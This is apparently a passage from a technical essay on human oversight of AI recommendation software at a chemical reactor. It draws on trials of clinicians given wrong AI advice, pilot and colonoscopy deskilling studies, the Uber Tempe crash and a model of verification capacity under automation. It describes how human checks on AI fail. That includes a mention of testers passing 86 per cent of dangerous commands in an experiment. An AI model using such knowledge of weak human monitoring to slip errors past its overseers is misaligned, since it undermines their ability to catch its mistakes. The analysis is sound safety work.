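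Other medical studies found smaller effects than the mammogram research did. Stein cites one in which junior doctors' accuracy in reading heart tracings fell from 57 to 48 per cent when researchers deliberately gave them wrong advice. In a study across 13 American states, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points from the same starting level. Stein also reports that clinicians in controlled studies switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 6 to 11 per cent of cases after consulting a decision aid. These totals probably include cases in which the aid was right, so the rate for wrong advice alone is probably higher.

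People may keep relying on wrong advice even after repeatedly seeing evidence against it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports experiments in which an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. Although doctors saw patients recover at the same rate whatever their classification, they gave the treatment more often to the "sensitive" patients and judged it more effective for them. This also happened in a second experiment, in which the treatment had no effect on anyone. At the reactor, a separate gauge gives the operator evidence against a bad recommendation, but that evidence helps only if the operator gives it more weight than the recommendation.

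### The heart-sound trial

A dangerous recommendation might come from software that is getting worse, for example after a sensor starts to drift, rather than from an isolated error. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice such a decline. They asked 48 physicians, 38 per cent of them still in their final year of medical school, to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The physicians were told the AI system was 96 per cent accurate, but the researchers set its advice to be right for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten.

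The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians agreed with wrong advice about 42 per cent of the time. The recordings had not become harder. Half the physicians classified each recording before seeing the advice, and the accuracy of those unaided answers did not change significantly from block to block.

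Committing to an answer before seeing the advice did not protect the physicians. In the last block, those who answered first got 52 per cent correct, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the advice from the start. Their confidence in their first answers had dropped as the system got worse, although those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that these physicians had begun to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a scale from 1 to 5.

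Only six of the 48 said afterwards, unprompted, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said so. A plant that relies on its operators to report faulty software could wait a long time for the first report, even when half the recommendations are wrong.

The trial is an imperfect guide to the size of the effect. The blocks always came in the same order. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as a further sign that something was wrong, which may have confused some physicians instead of alerting them. The physicians also had no patient to examine. But wrong advice was so common that it should have been easier to notice than one bad recommendation among 14,600.

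### Whether it matters that the advice comes from a machine

Zwaan and colleagues object that wrong information has this effect whatever its source. A doctor who hears a wrong diagnosis from a respected colleague may also stop looking. The trials cannot show whether this is right, because none of them gave a comparison group the same wrong advice attributed to a person. Qazi and colleagues compared wrong and right advice from a model, so they measured the harm of wrong advice, not whether it does more harm when it comes from AI.

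Some evidence suggests that the label matters, but not all of it points towards over-reliance. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) reports on an experiment in which education experts reviewed recommended marks for students' work. The experts corrected a harsh mark more when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is a news account of a study of exam marking, where the reviewers could easily see that a mark was harsh, so it is weak evidence on whether people find errors that are hard to see.

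The objection changes the explanation for the reactor operator's misses but not their probability, which is just as high if the operator would have believed a human adviser too. Swain and Guttmann devised their dependence formulas for people who check other people. Engineers have a better reason to apply those formulas to software if wrong advice misleads a checker in much the same way whether it comes from a colleague or a computer.

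It also affects what the plant should compare the software with. The operator would not necessarily be a better check if a shift engineer, rather than the software, recommended feed rates by telephone.

### The Swedish mammography trial

AI support can also make people better at finding danger. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without it. False alarms did not increase, and interim results had shown that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI support, though that difference could be due to chance.

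The trial is stronger evidence about real work than the experiments with planted errors, because the patients and the software were real. But it measured how many cancers radiologists and AI missed together, while a barrier analysis depends on how many the radiologists miss when the AI is wrong.

The two can differ widely. Suppose the AI fails to point out one cancer in ten. If the radiologists missed 80 per cent of those cancers and about 13 per cent of the rest, they would miss 19.5 per cent overall, the same share as in the trial. They would catch few of the cancers the AI missed but still miss fewer overall than the pairs without AI. All these rates except the 19.5 per cent are invented, but the example shows that the trial and Dratsch's experiment do not contradict each other.

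A plant can get the same mixed results. Suppose operators who set the feed rate without software would make three dangerous changes a year, and the software reduces this to one dangerous recommendation a year. Even if the operators approved every recommendation, and so contributed nothing as a barrier, runaways would fall from 0.0003 to 0.0001 a year. This benefit belongs in the frequency of the initiating event, and an engineer who also uses it to justify a low miss probability counts it twice.

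### People who reject good advice

Some people instead rely too little on the system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found reports of over-reliance or related biases in ten of them. Other studies described clinicians who dismissed alerts, were reluctant to use the system at all, or lost trust sharply after seeing an error, even when the system was performing within its expected limits.

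Operators can also fail to use good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether a language model helped 50 physicians with written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76 per cent for physicians with access to the model and 74 per cent for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, reports that a large trial of an AI stethoscope in British general practice did not significantly raise the number of heart failure diagnoses overall, mainly because many doctors did not use the device consistently.

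Doctors also do not necessarily copy what a model writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics that compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A statistical classifier did little better than chance at telling the two sets of notes apart. This is useful evidence against simple copying, but it does not show what the doctors would have done if the chatbot had been wrong.

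Rejecting advice helps only when the advice is wrong, so a sceptical operator is not necessarily a safe one. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, the AI's advice was right for 90 per cent of the recordings and the physicians scored 81 per cent, so they must have overruled correct advice in at least 8 per cent of cases. Later, the same physicians accepted wrong advice in large numbers, so their scepticism did not reliably protect against the AI's errors.

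At the reactor, a high rate of refusals does not prove that the operator would catch a dangerous recommendation. An operator who distrusts the software may refuse large increases on principle and still approve a small one that is dangerous because the feed is concentrated.

### Turning the results into a miss probability

The raw error rates in these trials are not yet miss probabilities for the reactor, because people also make mistakes without wrong advice. Radiologists disagree about mammograms, and junior doctors find heart tracings difficult. An engineer can allow for this with a simple model. It assumes that wrong advice misleads a certain share of people completely and leaves the others as accurate as before:

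share misled = 1 − (accuracy with wrong advice ÷ accuracy without it)

For the very experienced radiologists, this is 1 − 45.5 ÷ 82.3, or 0.45. The result has the same form as the weights in Swain and Guttmann's dependence formulas, but it comes from measurements instead of judgement. The miss probability is then:

miss probability = share misled + (1 − share misled) × ordinary HEP

The last column of the table applies this correction to a rested reactor operator who has a separate reading and a written limit that allows for feed concentration. This operator's ordinary HEP under SPAR-H was 0.021.

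| People tested | Accuracy without wrong advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | Share misled | Miss probability at the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior doctors, heart tracings | 57% | 48% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Physicians, heart sounds | 81% | 58% | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Physicians, written cases | 90.5% | about 62% | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Clinicians, autism diagnosis | 62.5% | 40% | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.45 | 0.46 |
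| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The autism figures come from *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, which tested a decision aid on experienced and inexperienced clinicians. The heart-sound comparison is between the first and last blocks.

Several of these shares are somewhat too high because the comparison group received good advice, which accounts for part of the gap. In the study across 13 states, harm from the biased advice made up about three-quarters of the gap between good and biased advice, and benefit from the good advice made up the rest. If the shares were reduced by a quarter, every miss probability in the table would still exceed 0.1.

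When the share misled is this large, the details of the earlier estimate matter much less. A tired operator's ordinary HEP was 0.105, five times the rested operator's, but with a share misled of 0.28, fatigue raises the miss probability only from 0.30 to 0.36. An engineer who refines the SPAR-H multipliers but leaves out over-reliance therefore omits the larger part of the miss probability.

The measured share should replace the dependence weight from THERP, because both represent the chance that the operator follows the software's error. The shared-probe cases keep their separate PFD of 1.

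The trials support a miss probability of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 for trained operators who have evidence of their own. A working value of 0.3 gives 1 × 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.00003 runaways a year. That is one in about 33,000 years, three times the tolerable frequency. A value of 0.2 gives twice the tolerable frequency, and 0.5 gives five times. For operators new to the job, a value near 0.75 would be easier to defend, although the testers in Anthropic's experiment did worse, letting through 86 per cent of dangerous commands.

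Bridges and colleagues apply the rule that an operator with a miss probability above 0.1 gets no credit. The plant would have to find its tenfold reduction elsewhere or show that its operators do much better than the doctors.

### How far the results apply to control rooms

A plant has one good argument that its operators will do better than the doctors did. The doctors had to weigh ambiguous evidence, such as a faint murmur, so advice could easily change their minds. A reactor operator with a written limit only has to compare two numbers. If the limit is 400 litres an hour and the software recommends 450, the operator is unlikely to think the recommendation is within the limit.

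Over-reliance can lead the operator to approve recommendations without making the comparison. The share misled is then the share of recommendations approved in this way. For a rested operator with an HEP of 0.021, the miss probability stays at or below 0.1 only if that share is no more than 8 per cent, which is between one and two of the 20 recommendations in a shift. This assumes that the operator skips checks at random. If the operator skips them mainly when the plant is disturbed, and disturbances also produce dangerous recommendations, even 8 per cent is too high.

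Most other differences favour the doctors. Wrong advice made up half the altered set in the trial by Qazi and colleagues and nearly a third of Dratsch's later mammograms, so attentive participants had a reason to be suspicious. They also worked on one task for about an hour, whereas the reactor operator does the job for years, alongside other duties and partly at night. Stein warns that familiarity with a reliable system can dull attention over months, which a short experiment cannot capture.

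Real consequences should make operators more careful than volunteers judging a written case, and operators know their plant better than a doctor knows an unfamiliar patient's recording. But pilots also know their aircraft well, and they still followed false alerts in the simulator. The results from the nuclear crews are more encouraging, although their software never gave them bad advice. There is little direct evidence on how control room operators respond to a rare, plausible and wrong recommendation.

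An engineer could therefore reasonably argue for a figure below 0.2 at a plant where the written comparison is quick and records show that operators make it nearly every time. Without such records, the plant has no basis for claiming that its operators resist bad advice better than experienced radiologists do, and 0.3 is a fairly generous assumption.

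## Allowing for lost skill and reduced staffing over time

A miss probability measured when the software is new applies to the operators working at the plant then. At the reactor, they probably set feed rates by hand for years before that. Five years later, some will have retired, the rest will have set hardly any feed rates by hand since the software arrived, and the company may have given each of them more equipment to look after. The barrier analysis will still contain the old figure unless somebody revises it.

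### How automation removes practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) explained why operators' skills decline. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over in abnormal conditions. Taking over requires skills that operators used to maintain by running the process themselves, but the computer now runs it.

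Manual control is one of those skills. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who has only monitored for years may perform like a beginner and be unable to tell whether a fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. Operators usually take over when something is already wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

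Knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. A reactor operator who has spent the night approving recommendations may not know it when they have to stop the feed by hand.

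In 1983, automated plants still relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Mitchell and colleagues raise the same concern about AI agents, whose users may never develop the skills needed to oversee them. Staff turnover can therefore weaken a barrier even if no operator loses skill. Suppose the reactor's four operators each have a miss probability of 0.3 and two of them retire. If their replacements start at 0.75, like the inexperienced radiologists, and get too little practice to improve, the average rises to about 0.53. The frequency of runaways then rises from three times the tolerable level to more than five times.

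Bainbridge offered arguments but few measurements. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. That conclusion still applies directly to the reactor.

### Which skills pilots lose

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at different levels of automation. Only two of them said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make) off. Even so, the pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the aircraft was mostly intact, if a little rusty.

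Their navigation was much worse. Without the computer that normally manages the route, only one of the 16 pilots completed the arrival, approach and missed approach with no significant error. They could still operate the older radio equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart.

Casner and colleagues also disabled the instrument-failure warnings without telling the pilots, then introduced faults. In two of the tests, the cockpit had a working duplicate of the faulty instrument.

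| Pilots, out of 16, who | Faulty altimeter | Faulty heading indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 |
| Strayed from the assigned altitude or heading | 12 | 6 |

This is close to what the reactor operator has to do with a separate temperature reading. Nearly every pilot noticed the problem, but about a third were not seen to check another instrument. To keep the miss probability at 0.1, the reactor operator can skip the comparison at most 8 per cent of the time. The sample was small, at 16 pilots, and they were flying an aircraft at the same time, but they also had a stronger cue than the reactor operator gets.

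Seven pilots said their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings. They did no better than the others, possibly because such training repeats a few familiar failures. A record of such training is therefore weak evidence that an operator can recognise an unfamiliar fault.

The experiment cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had given them the same tests before they began using automation. The more pilots' thoughts wandered, the more navigation errors they made. This fits the idea that skills fade when people stop following what the automation does, but it could also mean that inattentive people navigate badly with or without automation. All 16 pilots had first learned to fly by hand, and Casner and colleagues warn that the findings may not hold for pilots trained differently.

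At the reactor, operators will probably remember how to read a gauge and look up a limit. They are more likely to lose the ability to judge whether the limit still fits the feed, or whether the software's small cut in feed is enough.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Medicine provides the most direct measurements. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the AI was on.

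Budzyń and colleagues compared only colonoscopies performed without AI, from about the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

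This observational study had no comparison centres without AI, so other changes could explain the result. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study nearly doubled, and the mix of patients changed. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as would happen if those rates had been unusually high by chance. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), advised caution about concluding that AI alone was responsible.

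The examinations with AI add to the doubt. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, below the 28.4 per cent they had achieved earlier without it. Lost skill could explain this, but so could busier clinics or patients with fewer adenomas, either of which would lower the detection rates both with and without AI.

A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. From before the AI to after its removal, this share fell from 28.3 to 27.2 per cent among experienced doctors and rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent among inexperienced doctors.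 Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss of skill may therefore be real but temporary. The inexperienced doctors also had about a year and a half to improve between the first and last phases, which could hide a loss. The AI made no significant difference to the experienced doctors' detection rate while it was on, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

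The reactor is more like the Polish centres, because its operators keep using the software every day. If the Polish doctors looked less carefully because they expected help, extra practice might not restore their detection rate, but they would still have missed just as many adenomas.

Concern about skill loss is more common than good evidence of it. Scientific American reports a survey in which 77 per cent of American physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians only in the Polish study.

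An engineer can still use the result as a stress test. If the same share of patients had adenomas in both periods, the doctors' chance of finding an adenoma when one was present fell by about a fifth. If a reactor operator barely qualifies at launch by catching 90 per cent of dangerous recommendations, the same proportional fall would reduce that to 71 per cent. The miss probability would rise from 0.1 to 0.29, and runaways would occur nearly three times as often as is tolerable. The Polish figure is too uncertain to use as a standard correction, but a barrier that cannot withstand a loss of that size has very little margin.

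### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

A company need not be careless to let skills decline. The economist Li Gan and Eric Gan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, model the decision in Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. In the model, people and an automated checker look for the same kind of error. Each contributes evidence, on a scale where independent contributions add up, and the total E determines detection:

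share of errors detected = Φ(√E − 1.645)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and 1.645 is the value that keeps false alarms at 5 per cent. The table shows what happens after the checker has worked for a long time.

| | Weak checker | Medium checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence available without special skill | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Evidence from human skill | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
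| Evidence from the checker | 2.25 | 6.25 | 16 |
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |

With the strong checker, E is 16.73 while everything works and 0.73 when the checker fails. The square root of 0.73 is 0.85. Subtracting 1.645 gives −0.79, and 21.5 per cent of the standard normal curve lies below that value.

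The organisation in the model chooses how much practice and training to pay for, aiming to minimise the total cost of practice, training and missed errors. The first unit of skill raises detection from 47 to 59 per cent when the weak checker is working, but only from 99.1 to 99.4 per cent when the strong checker is working. That unit costs the same in both cases, so the organisation with the strong checker buys much less skill.

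The figures depend on several assumptions:

- People lose 15 per cent of their skill each period unless practice or training replaces it.
- The checker is out of action in 20 per cent of periods over the long run, and its failures tend to last.
- A failed checker provides no evidence, and everybody knows at once that it has failed.
- People's evidence is independent of the checker's, and they make full use of both.
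- The organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears the whole cost of missed errors.

Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration, so 21.5 per cent is not a forecast for any real workplace. The direction of the effect is more general. For a simplified two-period version, they prove that a better checker never increases investment in skill, as long as the checker reduces the number of errors an extra unit of skill would prevent. This condition can fail if a tool makes expert judgement more valuable.

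The assumption that everybody notices the failure is optimistic for the reactor, where a dangerous recommendation looks like any other. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, since operators tend to follow the software. A closer match would be a plant that installs a device to block feed rates above the written limit and relies on its operators only when the device is out of order.

Over a long simulated history, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the one with the weak checker. An analyst who entered 8.8 per cent as a PFD would conclude that the barrier met the reactor's requirement of 0.1. But if the dangerous error arrives just as the checker fails, the miss probability is 0.785. A barrier analysis needs the miss probability for the conditions in which the demand occurs.

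Retraining after the failure improves detection only slowly. In the simulation, detection rises from 21.5 to 36.2 per cent after one period and to 62.6 per cent after five. Gan and Gan also calculate how much skill an organisation must hold in advance. If people lose 10 per cent of their skill each period and new training first helps after four periods, the organisation must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.37 times the skill it needs. Promising to retrain operators if the software fails does not provide for those four periods.

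### Staffing, production pressure and the clean record

Companies often buy automation so that fewer people can run more equipment. If a company gives one operator four reactors instead of one, checking recommendations takes 56 per cent of the shift instead of 14, leaving less than half for all other work. The operator will probably shorten the checks, even without any loss of skill.

An hour of practice at setting the feed by hand also loses the plant some of the output it bought the software to gain. That loss appears in this month's figures, while the benefit may come years later and goes partly to neighbours who avoid an accident. Gan and Gan estimate the effect of this kind of incentive for the medium checker. If the organisation bears only 30 per cent of the harm from missed errors, it maintains less skill, and detection at the first failure falls from 50 to 23 per cent.

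A clean record is almost no evidence of how well the operator catches dangerous recommendations, though managers may cite one to justify such savings. At the reactor, the recommendation system makes about ten dangerous recommendations in ten years, and the trip and relief system together stop all but one in 10,000 of those the operator approves. The chance of ten years without a runaway is therefore 99.99 per cent if the operator misses a tenth of dangerous recommendations and 99.9 per cent if the operator misses all of them.

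Temperature trip activations are more informative, because the trip acts when the operator has missed something, but they are still rare. With a miss probability of 0.3, the plant has a 55 per cent chance of going two years without an activation, which is long enough for a manager to conclude that the operators have little to do.

### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how one person in the vehicle had become the last safety barrier.

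The car was travelling at 45 miles an hour, or about 20 metres a second. Its software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what its braking was designed to handle. Uber's design ruled out emergency braking in that case and relied on the operator to intervene. Uber had also turned off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them.

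The operator was looking down towards her mobile phone. The trade publication TTNews reported that she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. It also reported that her final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

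Uber had earlier reduced the number of operators in each test vehicle from two to one. A second operator might have been watching the road, or might have objected to a colleague who kept looking at a phone. Pairs can become complacent together, but with only one operator, nobody else was in the car to notice that the operator had stopped monitoring.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it traced to a poor safety culture. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

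The NTSB ruled out the operator's experience, her knowledge of the system and fatigue as factors, so lost skill was not the problem, and more driving practice would have done little to strengthen this barrier. Each of Uber's changes increased the company's reliance on one person's attention. An engineer who had assessed that person in a car with two operators and working emergency brakes would have needed to repeat the assessment after each change. Uber later made Volvo's warning and braking systems available while its own software was driving, and the NTSB credited this with restoring a layer of protection.

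### Minimum practice for reactor operators and pilots

Some regulators require a minimum amount of recent practice. Gan and Gan summarise the American rules:

| | Licensed nuclear reactor operator | Airline pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter | Three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within 90 days |
| After falling short | 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming | May not serve as a pilot until requalified |

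Nuclear operators must pass an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. These rules are much better than relying on memory. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manually flown approach better than total flying experience did.

Counting shifts or landings does not measure how often someone would detect a fault. Takeoffs and landings mainly exercise aircraft handling, the skill that Casner and colleagues found pilots retained best. They provide little practice in navigation or diagnosis with the automation off. Regulators may not even know how much manual flying pilots do. The American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to provide more of it in 2013, but in 2016 government auditors found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually. The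 annual test for nuclear plant operators measures performance, but only on the events it includes. Gan and Gan argue that the required detection rate should determine how much practice people get.

A chemical plant that copied the nuclear minimum would require each reactor operator to work five 12-hour shifts a quarter. The operator would handle 100 recommendations in those five shifts. If one recommendation in 14,600 is dangerous, an operator who worked only the minimum would see a dangerous one about every 36 years, and could follow the rule for an entire career without having to refuse one.

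## Redoing the barrier analysis for a semi-autonomous system

So far the reactor calculation has used one initiating event and one figure for the operator. Software that proposes or makes changes can be wrong in several ways, and the operator can catch only some of them, so the engineer needs a longer analysis:

1. List the dangerous recommendations as initiating events, each with its own frequency.
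2. For each event, work out what happens if the operator follows the software and if the operator overrides it.
3. Decide whether the software and the operator are two layers or one.
4. Multiply each event through the barriers and add the results.
5. Check how often each barrier will have to act.
6. Repeat the analysis whenever the autonomy, the volume of recommendations or the software version changes.

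### Listing the initiating events

The table breaks down the reactor's rate of one dangerous recommendation a year into three kinds and adds two events that this rate doesn't include. The frequencies are invented.

| Initiating event | Times per year | Miss probability | Demands on the trip per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended feed rate is above the written limit | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Rate is within the limit, but the feed is too concentrated | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
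| Recommended cut is too small for a warming reactor | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Software recommends nothing while the reactor warms | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Operator refuses a sound and urgent cut | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 0.64 |

The last row assumes that five of the sound recommendations each year are urgent cuts and that the operator wrongly refuses 2 per cent of them. The operator gets no credit for the two middle rows because refusing a small cut makes matters worse, and the operator has nothing to check when the system is silent.

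Multiplying 0.64 by 0.01 for the trip and 0.01 for the relief system gives 0.000064 runaways a year, more than six times the tolerable frequency. The single-event calculation, with the same miss probability of 0.3, gave a frequency only three times the tolerable one. Better checking would not close the gap. Even if the operator missed only a tenth of the recommendations above the limit, the total would still be nearly five times the tolerable frequency.

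Analysts often leave events off their lists. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* cites a review that found this problem in earlier studies, and recommends drawing a "demand tree". The analyst writes the hazardous event at the top and repeatedly asks how it could happen, covering start-up, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. The diagram omits barriers so that nobody dismisses a cause because a barrier already guards against it. Start-up deserves particular attention for recommendation software, since its developers probably had far less data from start-up than from normal running.

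The frequencies are harder to defend than the list. Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues point out in *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2024) that engineers have no agreed method for calculating how likely it is that software contains a serious weakness, or that the inputs that expose it will occur. There are usually too many possible inputs to test them all. An engineer should therefore treat "one dangerous recommendation a year" as an assumption and recalculate with three or ten.

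### The four branches

Each recommendation can be right or wrong, and the operator can follow or override it. *PSA Integration*, an online reference page on adding AI advice to probabilistic safety assessment, sets out the four resulting branches. The table applies them to the reactor, assuming that the operator follows a wrong recommendation with probability 0.3 and overrides 2 per cent of right ones.

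| Recommendation | Operator | Times per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Follows | 14,307 | Normal running |
| Sound | Overrides | 292 | Lost production, or danger if the cut was urgent |
| Dangerous | Follows | 0.3 | The trip has to act |
| Dangerous | Overrides | 0.7 | Safe, unless the reactor needed a larger cut |

*PSA Integration* counts the last branch as a success, which is too optimistic about the reactor when the recommended cut is too small and the operator refuses it without doing anything else.

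According to the same page, two quantities account for most of the uncertainty: how often the advice is right, and how often the operator accepts it without an independent check. Since neither has good data, the page suggests a screening test in which the analyst assumes pessimistic values for both and checks whether the plant is still safer with the software than without it.

If the plant would have three dangerous feed changes a year without the reactor software, as assumed earlier, the software passes as long as it makes fewer than three dangerous recommendations a year. But passing shows only that the plant is better off with the software than without it. At two dangerous recommendations a year and no credit for the operator, runaways would still be 20 times as frequent as the company tolerates.

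### Two layers or one

An analyst who enters both the software's error rate and the operator's miss probability treats the two as independent. The fuel-storage guidance offers two ways to decide whether that is justified. Under the simpler one, if the ordinary control system is involved in the initiating event, the analyst cannot credit any part of that system as a barrier, including the people who work through it. The other allows credit for one further layer, by a factor of at most ten, if the analyst can show that it is sufficiently independent of whatever failed. A stuck tank gauge, for example, need not rule out credit for the usual operator if a separate high-level alarm alerts them.

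The guidance requires separate sensors and separate valves for this second approach, because in practice sensors and valves cause most control system failures. The reactor operator has a separate temperature reading. But to stop the feed by hand, the operator also needs a separate valve in case the one the software moves is stuck open.

Extra software features do not add a layer. The guidance treats aids such as scheduling software and alarms that operators set as part of the operator's reliability, and says analysts should look for operators who rely on these aids to know when to act. If a supplier added a confidence score to each recommendation, the score could help the operator but would earn no separate credit, because it comes from the same software.

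Havtil, the Norwegian offshore regulator, commissioned the study by Markussen and colleagues from DNV, a Norwegian assurance company. The study concluded that for a barrier to work no matter what the software has done wrong, something completely independent of that software must detect the danger. Havtil's *AI on the fast track* repeats this conclusion and adds that lacking such detection is likely to limit where companies can safely introduce AI. The conclusion applies Havtil's existing barrier principles to AI and is not a new legal rule.

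Markussen and colleagues do not accept a manual override as independent if it runs on the same hardware as the AI, so a "reject" button on the recommendation screen would fail their test. They also warn that people may not notice small deviations, which is a problem for a process that runs close to its limits. A plant that introduces AI may therefore have to replace a manual shutdown with an automatic one, which needs more sensors and more complicated logic.

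In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, engineers at the energy company Equinor distinguish AI that acts as a barrier itself, for instance by shutting equipment down, from AI that affects how well equipment or people perform as barriers (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025). The reactor software affects the operator's performance, for better or worse, and also starts the dangerous sequence, so it has to be entered in two places in the barrier analysis. Ringstad and colleagues criticise existing approaches for relying too heavily on people as the ultimate barrier. Their framework is useful for sorting AI applications, but it does not yet include practical tools or a way to calculate a PFD.

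Specialists disagree about whether AI requires new methods. According to *PSA Integration*, existing dependence models do not handle the link between a person and an AI adviser well. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, argues that methods which start from the human task should still work, because the person's role matters, not how engineers built the technology. For the reactor, the calculation can keep the same structure as long as the miss probability comes from experiments in which operators receive wrong advice.

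Bye also suggests avoiding much of the problem by confining the AI to known inputs and outputs and basing the safety claim on conventional back-up systems. That claim requires much less evidence about the software, but it does require knowing how much demand will be placed on the back-up systems.

### Multiplying through

The table again uses a single initiating event, one dangerous recommendation a year, because this makes the operator's effect easiest to see.

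| Operator | Miss probability | Runaways per year | Compared with the tolerable frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the usual LOPA figure | 0.1 | 0.00001 | Equal |
| Working value from the medical trials | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 3 times |
| Less resistant to wrong advice | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 5 times |
| No credit | 1 | 0.0001 | 10 times |

A formal study gives no credit above 0.1, so it would use the last row for three of these four operators. The middle rows still help estimate how much an improvement would reduce the real risk.

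A change in autonomy can immediately move the plant from one row to another. For example, an operator who needs 12 minutes to refuse a recommendation is too slow for a 10-minute veto window. If the operator loses all credit as a result, the calculated frequency rises tenfold.

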